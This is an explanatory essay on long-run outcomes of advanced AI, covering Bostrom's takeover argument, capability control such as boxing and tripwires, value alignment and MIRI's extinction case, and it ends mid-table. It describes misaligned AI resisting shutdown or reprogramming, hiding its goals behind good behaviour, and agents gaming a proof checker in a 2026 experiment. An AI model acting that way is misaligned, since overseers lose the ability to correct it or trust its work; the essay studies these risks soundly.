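# The Long-Run Outcomes of Advanced AI: Alignment, Displacement and the Futures Between Them

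## The terms of the question: control, alignment and the number of powers

The long-run outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the conditions the world might settle into once machines can do nearly all intellectual work far better than people. Much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers from the early 2000s and 2014 book *Superintelligence* raised the worries that people might be unable to control such machines and that the machines might have the wrong aims. Most later positions build on Bostrom's views or respond to them. Researchers have described many futures besides the two that popular accounts tend to present, in which either the machines share our aims and life goes very well, or they don't and humanity is finished. A reader needs about a dozen terms to follow the discussion.

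### Superintelligence and takeoff

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community doesn't qualify either. Scientists together can do things that none of them could do alone, but they are too loosely connected to count as one intellect, and the community is worse than any of its members at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. The definition doesn't depend on what a superintelligence runs on, so it could be a single computer or a tightly linked group of AI systems. A system that could direct a national laboratory's research, negotiate its contracts and settle its staff disputes,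 all better than the best person alive, would be a fair candidate.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom thought it might take days rather than years. His later book distinguishes three speeds, which Barnett (2020) sets out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, calls a rise over several months a "hard" takeoff, though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

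The length of a takeoff matters more than its date. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030. If superintelligence follows in 2060, legislatures have time to pass laws, and engineers can test each system before they build a stronger one. If it follows a week later, the world has to rely on the safeguards already in place.

### Control and alignment

Bostrom called the central difficulty the control problem. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, describes it as the problem of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. One response is to lock the system in a secure box without changing its preferences. Alignment instead removes the difference in preferences, so that the operator has less need of the box.

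But aligned with whom? The word means little until somebody answers that, and two answers dominate.

In Christiano's definition of intent alignment, an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts A as aligned, because A was trying to get H what H wanted. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned assistant can misread an instruction or miss a harmful side effect, and could even build an unaligned AI by mistake.

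Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what a motive is in a machine, and the goal that engineers trained it on is a poor guide. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet few people try to maximise their number of descendants. "What H wants" is even harder to define. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), an essay that maps where AI might lead, requires more than trying. It defines an intent-aligned AI as one that reliably follows its operator's intent and takes only actions the operator would approve. This stricter definition is more useful for thinking about who ends up with power, because an AI that tries to do what a ruler wants but often fails gives the ruler little power.

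Value alignment means that the AI acts on good or widely shared values, even where its operator would order otherwise. If an operator asks for help making a virus more contagious in order to release it, an intent-aligned AI helps, while a value-aligned one refuses. Value alignment can still go wrong if the AI's makers choose the wrong values. Borretti speaks only of "an impersonal system of values", and imagines makers who build in a form of utilitarianism that weighs all species equally. Their AI calculates that eighty kilograms of insects yield more utility than an eighty-kilogram human, and acts accordingly. It has the values its makers specified, but few people would call those values good.

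Many definitions blur the distinction. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), writers commonly describe alignment as making AI act in accordance with "human intentions or values", although intentions and values can differ greatly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this difference as a dilemma. An AI with superhuman abilities might seize power if its goals differ from its designers', but if its goals match, it will pursue bad outcomes when the people it serves are thoughtless or malicious.

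Writers also use "misaligned" in two senses. Some mean an AI that misses a target somebody set, and others mean any AI whose behaviour turns out to do harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a good case against the looser sense: if every bad result proves misalignment, the word explains every failure and nobody can test the explanation. Setting the target beforehand avoids this problem, and it keeps "aligned AI leads to a good future" from being true by definition.

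### One power or many

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Under this definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, need not be an AI or a tyranny. It could be a democratic world republic, a human dictatorship over the whole planet, or a moral code that people everywhere adopted and enforced on one another closely enough to coordinate the world. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, where huge numbers of people pursue their own ends, and allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its course. Even a superintelligent singleton could enforce only a few background conditions and stay almost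 invisible in daily life.

Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely leave. But a bad singleton would leave people nowhere to emigrate to, no neighbours to intervene, and no better place for reformers to point to, all remedies that exist when an ordinary state turns bad. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, by one route or another. Arguments about AI focus most on the route through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

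A multipolar outcome is a world in which several powers persist and none can overrule the rest. The word comes from international relations, where it strictly means more than two centres of power (EA Forum, 2021). Writers on AI usually apply it to any number above one, so a lasting standoff between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one would count. Such worlds are harder to forecast, since even peaceful powers can blunder into a war. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes that one has to know how the agents interact as well as what each is like.

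### What humans could lose

Displacement means that humans no longer determine the future, whether or not they survive. If AI systems ran every large company and ministry, and human decisions no longer changed what those bodies did, humans would have been displaced even if everyone lived comfortably. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's will, or through people handing over decisions one at a time. In a human takeover, by contrast, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize control from everyone else.

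Disempowerment is the narrower case in which humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It distinguishes relative disempowerment, where people stay rich in absolute terms but their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. A pensioner with a generous income in a country where neither votes nor work give people any influence is a small-scale example of the relative form.

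An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. An engineered plague that killed everyone would clearly qualify. Cases with survivors are harder to classify. A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, considers a repressive regime that limits humanity's potential without destroying it. The report says that potential "isn't binary" and proposes counting any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

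Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 points and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected value of 80. If a new regime cuts that chance to 20%, the expected value falls by three-quarters, to 20. This counts as an existential catastrophe under the institute's definition, even though the good future remains possible and the regime may yet fall. Under the older definition, we would have to wait to learn whether the loss was permanent before calling it one.

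Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control could stop internal challengers from ever emerging, and so last indefinitely. But most people would welcome some kinds of lock-in, such as a ban on slavery so secure that no later government could undo it.

### Three questions that people run together

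These terms let us distinguish three ways of dividing the future in two: whether the machines are aligned or misaligned, whether one agency or many end up in charge, and whether the future is very good or nearly worthless. In conversation people confuse the three, so that "we solved alignment" comes to mean "everything turned out well", and "many AIs" comes to mean "nobody can dominate us". Four examples show why this is a mistake.

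- **An aligned singleton:** one superintelligence acts on widely shared values, keeps the peace and otherwise lets people live as they choose.
- **A misaligned singleton:** one superintelligence cares only about making paperclips and uses up everything, people included, to make them.
- **Many AIs, humans flourishing:** rival AIs hold one another in check, while people keep enough property and political power to share in the new wealth.
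- **Many AIs, humans displaced:** AI-run firms compete so hard that human work no longer pays for food, and human wishes stop affecting what the economy makes.

The number of powers doesn't determine how well things go, since both good and dreadful futures can have one power or many.

Alignment doesn't settle the outcome either. In the last example, every AI might be doing exactly what its owner wants, which is to cut costs and beat the competition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. An intent-aligned singleton would obey a cruel operator, and the future would be terrible. With some luck, humans could also survive AI that is clearly misaligned. Borretti describes superintelligences with alien goals that are neither hostile nor careless enough to destroy us, and that mostly go off to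 other stars and leave people alone.

Some researchers already treat these questions separately. The risk taxonomy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) records intent separately from the number of agents, and classifies gradual loss of control as unintended and caused by many agents. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought expects aligned superintelligence to solve some challenges but not all, partly because some will arise before it exists. For instance, agreements to share power may be feasible only before superintelligence arrives.

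These questions are logically independent, meaning that an answer to one doesn't force an answer to another, but the answers can still be strongly correlated. Someone can accept all four examples and still think that misaligned superintelligence would very probably be a disaster. The division by value also needs its own argument, because it assumes that there is little between the extremes. Philosophers call a precise version of this assumption Dichotomy, and the remark that potential isn't binary is a reason not to take it for granted.

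As of December 2026, several companies are in close competition. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports a price war, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers. The best models, working as agents, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they do worse where the work calls for judgment (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Methods for aligning them remain imperfect, and outside checks on the results can be limited. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

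Eight outcomes follow, one at a time, starting with the one Bostrom made famous.

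## Bostrom's case: the first superintelligence decides the future

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the first project to build a superintelligence could pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The system would then take charge of the world, and its goals would determine what happens from then on. Those goals could be almost anything, and nearly all of them would give the system reasons to take resources that people need. Bostrom writes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct", but he doesn't treat this as certain, and he also examines a world with many superintelligences.

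Bostrom's 2003 paper already contained most of this argument. Bostrom argued that getting from the machines of the time to human level looked much harder than getting from human level to superintelligence, so the second step might be quick. A superintelligence could design better hardware for itself and improve its own code. Copies would cost almost nothing beyond the computers to run them. Bostrom expected its early inventions to include weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The designers would choose its original motives and might never be able to correct a bad choice. Bostrom therefore puts reducing existential risk ahead of reaching the benefits sooner.

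### How a lead turns into control

A project gains a decisive strategic advantage when the gap between its abilities and everyone else's grows large enough. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's view that the gap widens when takeoff is fast, when ideas spread slowly, or when the technology makes staying ahead easier the further ahead a project is. In the past races Bostrom looked at, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Whether that is a large lead depends on how fast the technology is moving.

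Suppose the leading project reaches human-level AI three months before its nearest rival, and both then follow the same path to superintelligence. On an arbitrary scale, human-level AI scores 1 and superintelligence scores 1,000.

| Length of takeoff | Rival's score when the leader reaches 1,000 | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | Below 1, and still ten weeks short of human level | More than 1,000 times |
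| Three years, steady growth | About 560 | 1.8 times |
| Three years, accelerating growth | About 12 | 84 times |

In all three cases the rival is due to finish three months after the leader. The cases differ in how far the leader outmatches the rival during those months. In the three-week takeoff, no one else has even a human-level AI to defend the world when the leader finishes. In the steady three-year takeoff, abilities multiply by ten every year and the rival is 33 months along a 36-month path, so the leader is only 1.8 times as capable. That is enough for a commercial advantage, but not enough to dictate terms to the world.

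The last row uses hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the system improves. Here the score after *t* months is 36.036 / (36.036 − *t*). The leader takes 18 months to go from 1 to 2, then goes from about 35 to 1,000 in the final month. A rival three months behind has made almost none of that gain when the leader reaches 1,000. Grace reports that Bostrom makes the same point without numbers, saying that a second project can begin its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior at the decisive moment. So a long takeoff protects the rivals only if growth stays fairly even.

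A group with a large advantage over its rivals may not use it to take control. The United States was the only nuclear power for a few years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people are wary of large gambles. One of Grace's readers suggested that a government would probably decline a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI without that caution, and with the resources of the wider universe to gain, might accept. It might also have less trouble with disloyal subordinates, who have ruined many human plans.

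Governments could step in before any of this happened. Bostrom expects that states that saw a takeoff coming would want to monitor or take over the leading projects. Large projects would be easy to find, but a small one that had planned for secrecy from the start would be harder to detect. He thinks a small project might succeed if most of the necessary ideas were already public.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

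In late 2026, several companies are in a price war, and none appears to be far ahead of the rest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists candidate refutations from both OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude of the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard some computing problems are. Both date from 2026, which suggests that the two companies are no more than months apart on that kind of work.

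The same report converts a lead in time into a lead in computing. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computing. The product is a little over 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". At that rate, which is the steady case in the table, a one-year lead gives ten times the runner-up's effective compute. A three-month lead gives 1.8 times, which is not enough to conquer the world.

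But a gap in months measures how far apart two developers are at the present rate of progress, and Bostrom's argument is about what happens when that rate changes. The same three-month lead that would be trivial in a steady takeoff would be overwhelming in one that lasted three weeks. We can also infer little from released products about what a company is running privately, which matters a great deal if the first sign of a takeoff is a laboratory using its best system to do its own research. A lead can also disappear overnight. The reader who posed the 50% gamble noted that a country breaking out of a nuclear-sharing project still has to build reactors and find fissile material, while one leaving a joint AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

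### Any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. If he is right, we can't assume, as many people do, that a superintelligence in charge of the future would be wise, or would at least see that it's pointless to cover the Earth in paperclips. It could be very good at prediction and planning and use those skills only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

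Even if there are moral truths that anyone who fully understands them wants to act on, Bostrom argues that a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding takes. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. You could call him irrational, but he might still carry out his strange plans brilliantly.

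The thesis has exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical ideals and as physical machines.

Either version is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't tell us how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, so it can't show that bad goals are likely. Showing that requires a further claim, which Bostrom also makes, that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This was plausible when people pictured programmers writing out a goal by hand. It is less obviously true of systems that learn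 from vast amounts of human writing, since their makers would have to make a special effort to produce one that values only pi. They could still end up with a system whose goals are subtly wrong, but showing that requires an argument about training, which orthogonality doesn't provide.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

If a superintelligence could want anything, predicting what it would do sounds hopeless. Bostrom thinks some of its behaviour is predictable anyway, because certain things are useful whatever you are after. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and it builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom discusses five such things:

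- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its goals:** if somebody changes what it wants, its present goal will probably go unmet.
- **Greater intelligence:** better decisions make success more likely.
- **Better technology:** it can get more of what it wants out of the same materials.
- **Resources:** matter, energy and computing power serve almost any purpose.

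Modest goals don't necessarily avoid the problem. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it counts them repeatedly, because it can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if nothing else it could do is worth more, it will keep checking and acquiring equipment to check with.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make itself a more trustworthy partner, and one with good advisers might not bother to become cleverer. The most important exception is an agent with rivals. The case for unlimited expansion is clearest for a singleton, which has nobody to stop it and an empty universe to expand into. Among agents of similar power, grabbing resources may start a fight or come too late, and Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand how such agents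 would reason. So the claim that the first system would take everything depends heavily on the earlier claim that it would have no equals.

A superintelligence with no equals could destroy humanity without any hostility toward people. If its goal were to calculate digits of pi, it would cooperate with people for as long as doing so produced more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying them, it would have every reason to do so, because people are made of useful matter and might try to switch it off. We could not have inferred its goal from its earlier good behaviour.

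### Limiting what the system can do

Bostrom describes two broad ways to respond: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

*Superintelligence 13*, another instalment of the reading guide, describes the main forms of capability control. Boxing minimizes the system's contact with the outside world. Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it does better by cooperating, much as wages and courts do with people. Tripwires are tests, unknown to the system, that shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

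Bostrom thinks all of these methods can only delay the danger. One reason is that restricting a system to make it safer also makes it less useful. A system that had no contact with anyone would be perfectly safe but useless, and one that answers questions can affect the world through its answers. Similarly, a system stunted enough to be harmless may be too limited to be worth running. The other reason is competition. If one careful project keeps its superintelligence in a box, a less careful one will eventually build another and let it out, and the boxed system will be unable to help. In this respect capability control is like a slowdown in research. The guide acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained system might do enough useful work to make the world more stable.

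Some writers think the problem is easier than Bostrom does. Brian Clegg, a science writer who reviewed the book favourably, wondered why people couldn't just pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expected engineers to notice when an AI makes decisions they regret and reprogram it, as they always do. But on Bostrom's premises, a system that acts to preserve its goals would try to prevent the reprogramming, and a system that can copy itself need not depend on one power station. Kelly's view is plausible for a slow takeoff, where mistakes arrive early and are small enough to fix, but much less plausible for a takeoff of three weeks.

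Robin Hanson, an economist and one of Bostrom's most persistent critics, questions the emphasis on controlling the system's values. People trust their neighbours because they all live under the same laws and institutions, not because they have checked that their values match. Hanson thinks it matters more that AIs join those institutions, and keep the peace with one another through them, than that they have the right values. This answer is attractive if there are many AIs of comparable strength, but it would do little to restrain a singleton, which could ignore the courts.

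### Giving it the right goals

If limits only delay the danger, somebody eventually has to give the system goals that people can accept. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem, and it is hard partly because of timing. An AI that is still simple can't represent an idea like "fairness" or "a good life". By the time it can understand such ideas, it may already have other goals and resist any attempt to replace them.

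*Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the guide, describes several ways Bostrom considers of getting round this problem. Programmers could write the values out by hand, which would mean defining "happiness" precisely enough for a machine to act on. They could breed artificial agents and keep the ones with decent values, on the model of human evolution. They could reward a learning system when it behaves well, and hope that it comes to care about good behaviour and not just the reward. They could copy the way children seem to pick up values from experience. Or they could use what Bostrom calls motivational scaffolding, which gives the system simple temporary goals while it learns about the world. They would then replace these with the real goals once the system has the concepts to understand them, but before it can prevent the change.

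Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thinks Bostrom overstates the problem. He argues that a superintelligence able to manipulate people would already have to understand very well what they consider right and wrong. He proposes choosing a group of admirable people, all of them dead so that the AI can't change their minds. The AI would read their biographies and be told not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

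Davis has been largely right that AI would come to understand morality. Today's systems discuss moral questions fluently, and nobody had to define "cruelty" in terms of memory addresses. But a con artist can also understand what people think is right without acting on it. Davis finds it hard to see why getting an AI that understands morality to follow it would be technically difficult, but according to the orthogonality thesis, this is the difficult part.

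Even if we could give a superintelligence any values we liked, we might choose badly. A superintelligence that enforced the moral opinions of 1700 would be defending slavery today. Bostrom therefore favours an indirect approach, in which the designers pick a method for finding the right values and leave the system to carry it out. In the EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity*, Pablo describes this approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

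The best-known method comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed it a decade before Bostrom's book in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under his proposal, an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had grown closer to the people they wish they were. "Volition" here means roughly what somebody would want on reflection. To extrapolate it, the AI starts from how a person makes decisions now and works out what they would want if, for example, they knew more (Arbital, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*).

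A town might want a dam without knowing that the reservoir will fill with silt within ten years. An AI that followed the residents' stated wishes would build it, but one that extrapolated their wishes would work out what they would want if they had read the geological survey, and probably wouldn't. Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do this for everyone alive and act only where the improved versions of people agree.

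But they might not converge. Some disagreements come from ignorance and would disappear with better information, as the one about the dam might, but others may not. Suppose one person cares most about liberty and another about loyalty to family and tradition. Both could learn every relevant fact, think for a thousand years, and end up further apart than they started. The AI would then have few agreed wishes to act on, perhaps little more than preventing disasters. That might be a good result, but the AI would be far from able to tell us what the best future looks like.

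One person's wishes may also conflict with each other. Most people would find a life wired to a machine that gave them constant pleasure bleak, because they would have nothing left to strive for. Yet people strive for things because they want to have them. Granting any one of these wishes seems to make the world better, but granting them all would again leave people with nothing to strive for. A procedure that resolves such conflicts has to favour some wishes over others, and its designers decide which. They also decide whose wishes count, and whether to include children, animals or people not yet born. The designers therefore still make moral choices, though fewer than if they wrote the values out themselves.

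Davis objects to letting a superintelligence work out morality for itself, because it might conclude that humans deserve to be replaced. He would feel safer with one guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. He offers this only as a minimum standard, and it is sensible protection against extermination. But it would be a poor guide for the next million years, since it would settle moral questions that people have barely started to think about.

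### Hanson's objection: progress is spread over many firms

This matters most if a single project pulls ahead, and Hanson doubts that one will. In their long-running argument about sudden takeoffs, he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether there are "architectural" innovations, single changes to a system's overall design that have very large effects. Hanson worked in AI research for nine years and, in a passage Grace quotes, says he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, success depended on getting a lot of details right. If intelligence consists of thousands of small improvements made in hundreds of places, no firm has all of them, and firms will do better by trading with each other than by working alone.

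In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thinks a 10,000-fold jump is conceivable but unlikely, because new technologies usually spread. A small group with a good invention makes more by selling it than by hiding it. Grace similarly argues that whoever invented writing held one of the most powerful technologies in history, but would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world.

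One reply is that a project doesn't need to match the world's whole economy if it can seize what others have made. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires is the usual example. A few hundred men brought down states of millions, with enormous help from disease and local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in the discussion of Grace's guide that the allies make the comparison stronger, since an AI could play human factions off against each other too. But Christiano suspects that a firm which came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have the state confiscate its assets than to get away with robbing everyone else.

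Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that one project could win even without a sudden jump. In his toy model, projects can publish their discoveries or keep them private. If the leader makes ten discoveries a month, nine rivals make five each, and everyone publishes, then every project has 55. If they all keep their discoveries private, the leader gains five on each rival every month, even though the rivals together discover far more. Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning to sketch how a project might get between 0.3 and 3 years ahead. A few months later he decided that a key part of the argument was flawed, and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and offers an improved version. The model is still useful for showing that openness does much to keep rivals level, and so that the world would be riskier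 if laboratories stopped publishing.

RAND, an American research organisation, approaches the problem through the idea of a "decisive economic advantage". A firm or country with better AI uses it to earn more, spends the money on improving its AI, and pulls further ahead. An early lead lasts if this loop runs faster for the leader than for those behind. Such an advantage can arise without a sudden takeoff, which makes it a more serious worry for people who share Hanson's view of how technology develops.

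The evidence so far favours Hanson. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's improvement in algorithms to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But they also describe how automation could change who makes these improvements. Keeping chips improving at their historic pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training human scientists takes years. A company with capable artificial researchers could run 20 times as many of them within hours by moving computers from other work. Thousands of small improvements could then accumulate inside one firm.

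This is the best case for Bostrom's side of the dispute, but artificial researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips. Genewein and colleagues say that no historical precedent exists for forecasting such a process, and that it could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between. Hanson's experience of AI research comes from a time when humans did all of it, so it can't settle the question either.

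### A collective as the first superintelligence

The DeepMind report describes a less tidy transition than the one Bostrom's argument tends to bring to mind, in which a single machine suddenly becomes far cleverer than everyone else. The report starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by its definition, should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

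Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and several could happen at once. Developers might keep adding computing power and data. They might find a new method that replaces today's. AI might improve AI, in the loop that Bostrom had in mind. Or superintelligence might emerge from many ordinary AGIs working together, much as a research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone.

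The scientific community was too loosely connected to meet Bostrom's definition, but a collective of AIs might meet it. Its members could share memories directly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, without layers of management. The members might all be copies of one system, or specialists that trade services in a market.

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on which of these it is. A million copies in one company's data centres, all working towards that company's ends, could take over as effectively as a single machine. But if a million agents worked for thousands of different owners, they could together be far cleverer than all of humanity without putting anyone in a position to rule. Grace pointed out in 2014 that the instances of an AI may be hugely capable in total and still not be a single strategic unit. Bostrom's argument treats the arrival of superintelligence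 and the arrival of a single power as one event. The collective route doesn't refute him, but it means that superintelligence could arrive without a single power.

It also complicates the idea that the first system's goals settle everything. A collective may have aims that none of its members has, as a company can pursue growth that few of its staff care about, or its members may disagree. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures as part of a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, but some agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the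 objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it.

Bostrom would recognise the systems that pursue a target by whatever means their overseers have failed to block, and Hanson would recognise a population in which some members try to enforce the rules on the rest but fail for lack of institutions. This was one experiment with a fairly harmless kind of cheating, so we can't infer from it how agents that are much more capable would behave with more at stake.

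The report predicts a series of large changes to society rather than the single step people often imagine. It lists many things that could slow the process, including the difficulty of measuring a system's progress once it surpasses the people who evaluate it. A slower, less steady transition gives rivals more time to catch up, but one project could still pull ahead at the end, as the accelerating row of the table shows.

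### What Bostrom has said since 2024

Bostrom's advice has changed more visibly than his underlying argument. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) contrasts the precautionary tone of his 2014 book with a new working paper on the best time to build superintelligence, and describes the paper as a case for cautious acceleration. According to the description of *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a podcast interview from May, he believes "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". Someone can consistently think that the first superintelligence might decide the future, and might decide it badly, but that the chance of a good outcome is worth the danger.

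In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom said that the most advanced models are starting to become situationally aware and capable of strategic thinking. A situationally aware model has some knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone may be testing it. Tripwires, one method of capability control, work only on a system that doesn't know they are there, so they are already becoming less effective if Bostrom is right about current models.

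## Misaligned AI takes over: extinction, survival without power, or succession

Bostrom thought a misaligned superintelligence could easily destroy humanity. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's almost certainly would. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. He and Yudkowsky think it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it, because neither would control it.

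MIRI's online essay *The Problem* makes the same case in five premises. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. They think people may eventually learn to build superintelligence safely, but that this could take several generations of researchers.

Four of the argument's five premises lead to extinction, and the fifth is about preventing it. For the probability of extinction to be above 90%, each of the four has to be at least about 97% likely, given the ones before it. Someone who thought each was 80% likely would agree with MIRI at every step but put the probability of extinction at 41%.

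### The five premises

The first premise is that AI won't stop at human level. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, while a company can often make an AI bigger by connecting more chips.

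Few people who work on AI would dispute that machines can surpass humans, but it is less clear how long they would stay near human level. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *The problem* objects that MIRI's outlook depends heavily on a very fast takeoff. The commenter thinks it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely if people had three years to work with near-human systems before those systems became obviously superintelligent.

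MIRI's second premise is that a superintelligence will pursue goals, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish always plays to win, and it changes its plan as soon as a move blocks it. A system that could run a large engineering project for a year would need the same persistence, because things always go wrong on such projects. Companies are trying to build such systems because they would be useful, but a system this persistent would also treat someone trying to switch it off as an obstacle.

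The third premise is that the AI's goals will be the wrong ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't show this, so the premise needs a separate argument about training. Engineers choose a learning algorithm that adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, but they don't write a modern AI's goals and can't read them off from the trained network. Like Christiano, MIRI compares training to evolution, using the example of the human sweet tooth, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

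Researchers distinguish outer alignment (choosing the right goal) from inner alignment (getting the system to adopt it). MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Developers can't yet reliably get a system to adopt a goal they choose, even a badly worded one of the kind people worry about.

Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error. MIRI thinks that won't work here, because nobody can safely test a system that has a chance of seizing power. Tests on a system with no such chance would reveal little about how it would act if it had one, especially if it knew it was being tested.

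The comparison with evolution is weaker than MIRI suggests because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model, notice that it has learned something they didn't want, and retrain it. But they can only correct the faults they notice, and a capable system might hide some.

### How small an error would be enough?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an idealised case of imperfect alignment. In its simplest model, training guarantees that an agent's values match human values in all but a fraction β of the possible states of the world. The agent then steers the world, with increasing power, towards the states it values most. If humans don't consider any state perfect, values that meet this guarantee can still lead to the worst possible result whenever β is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of states, so an error about a single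 state is enough.

Their example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches.

| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
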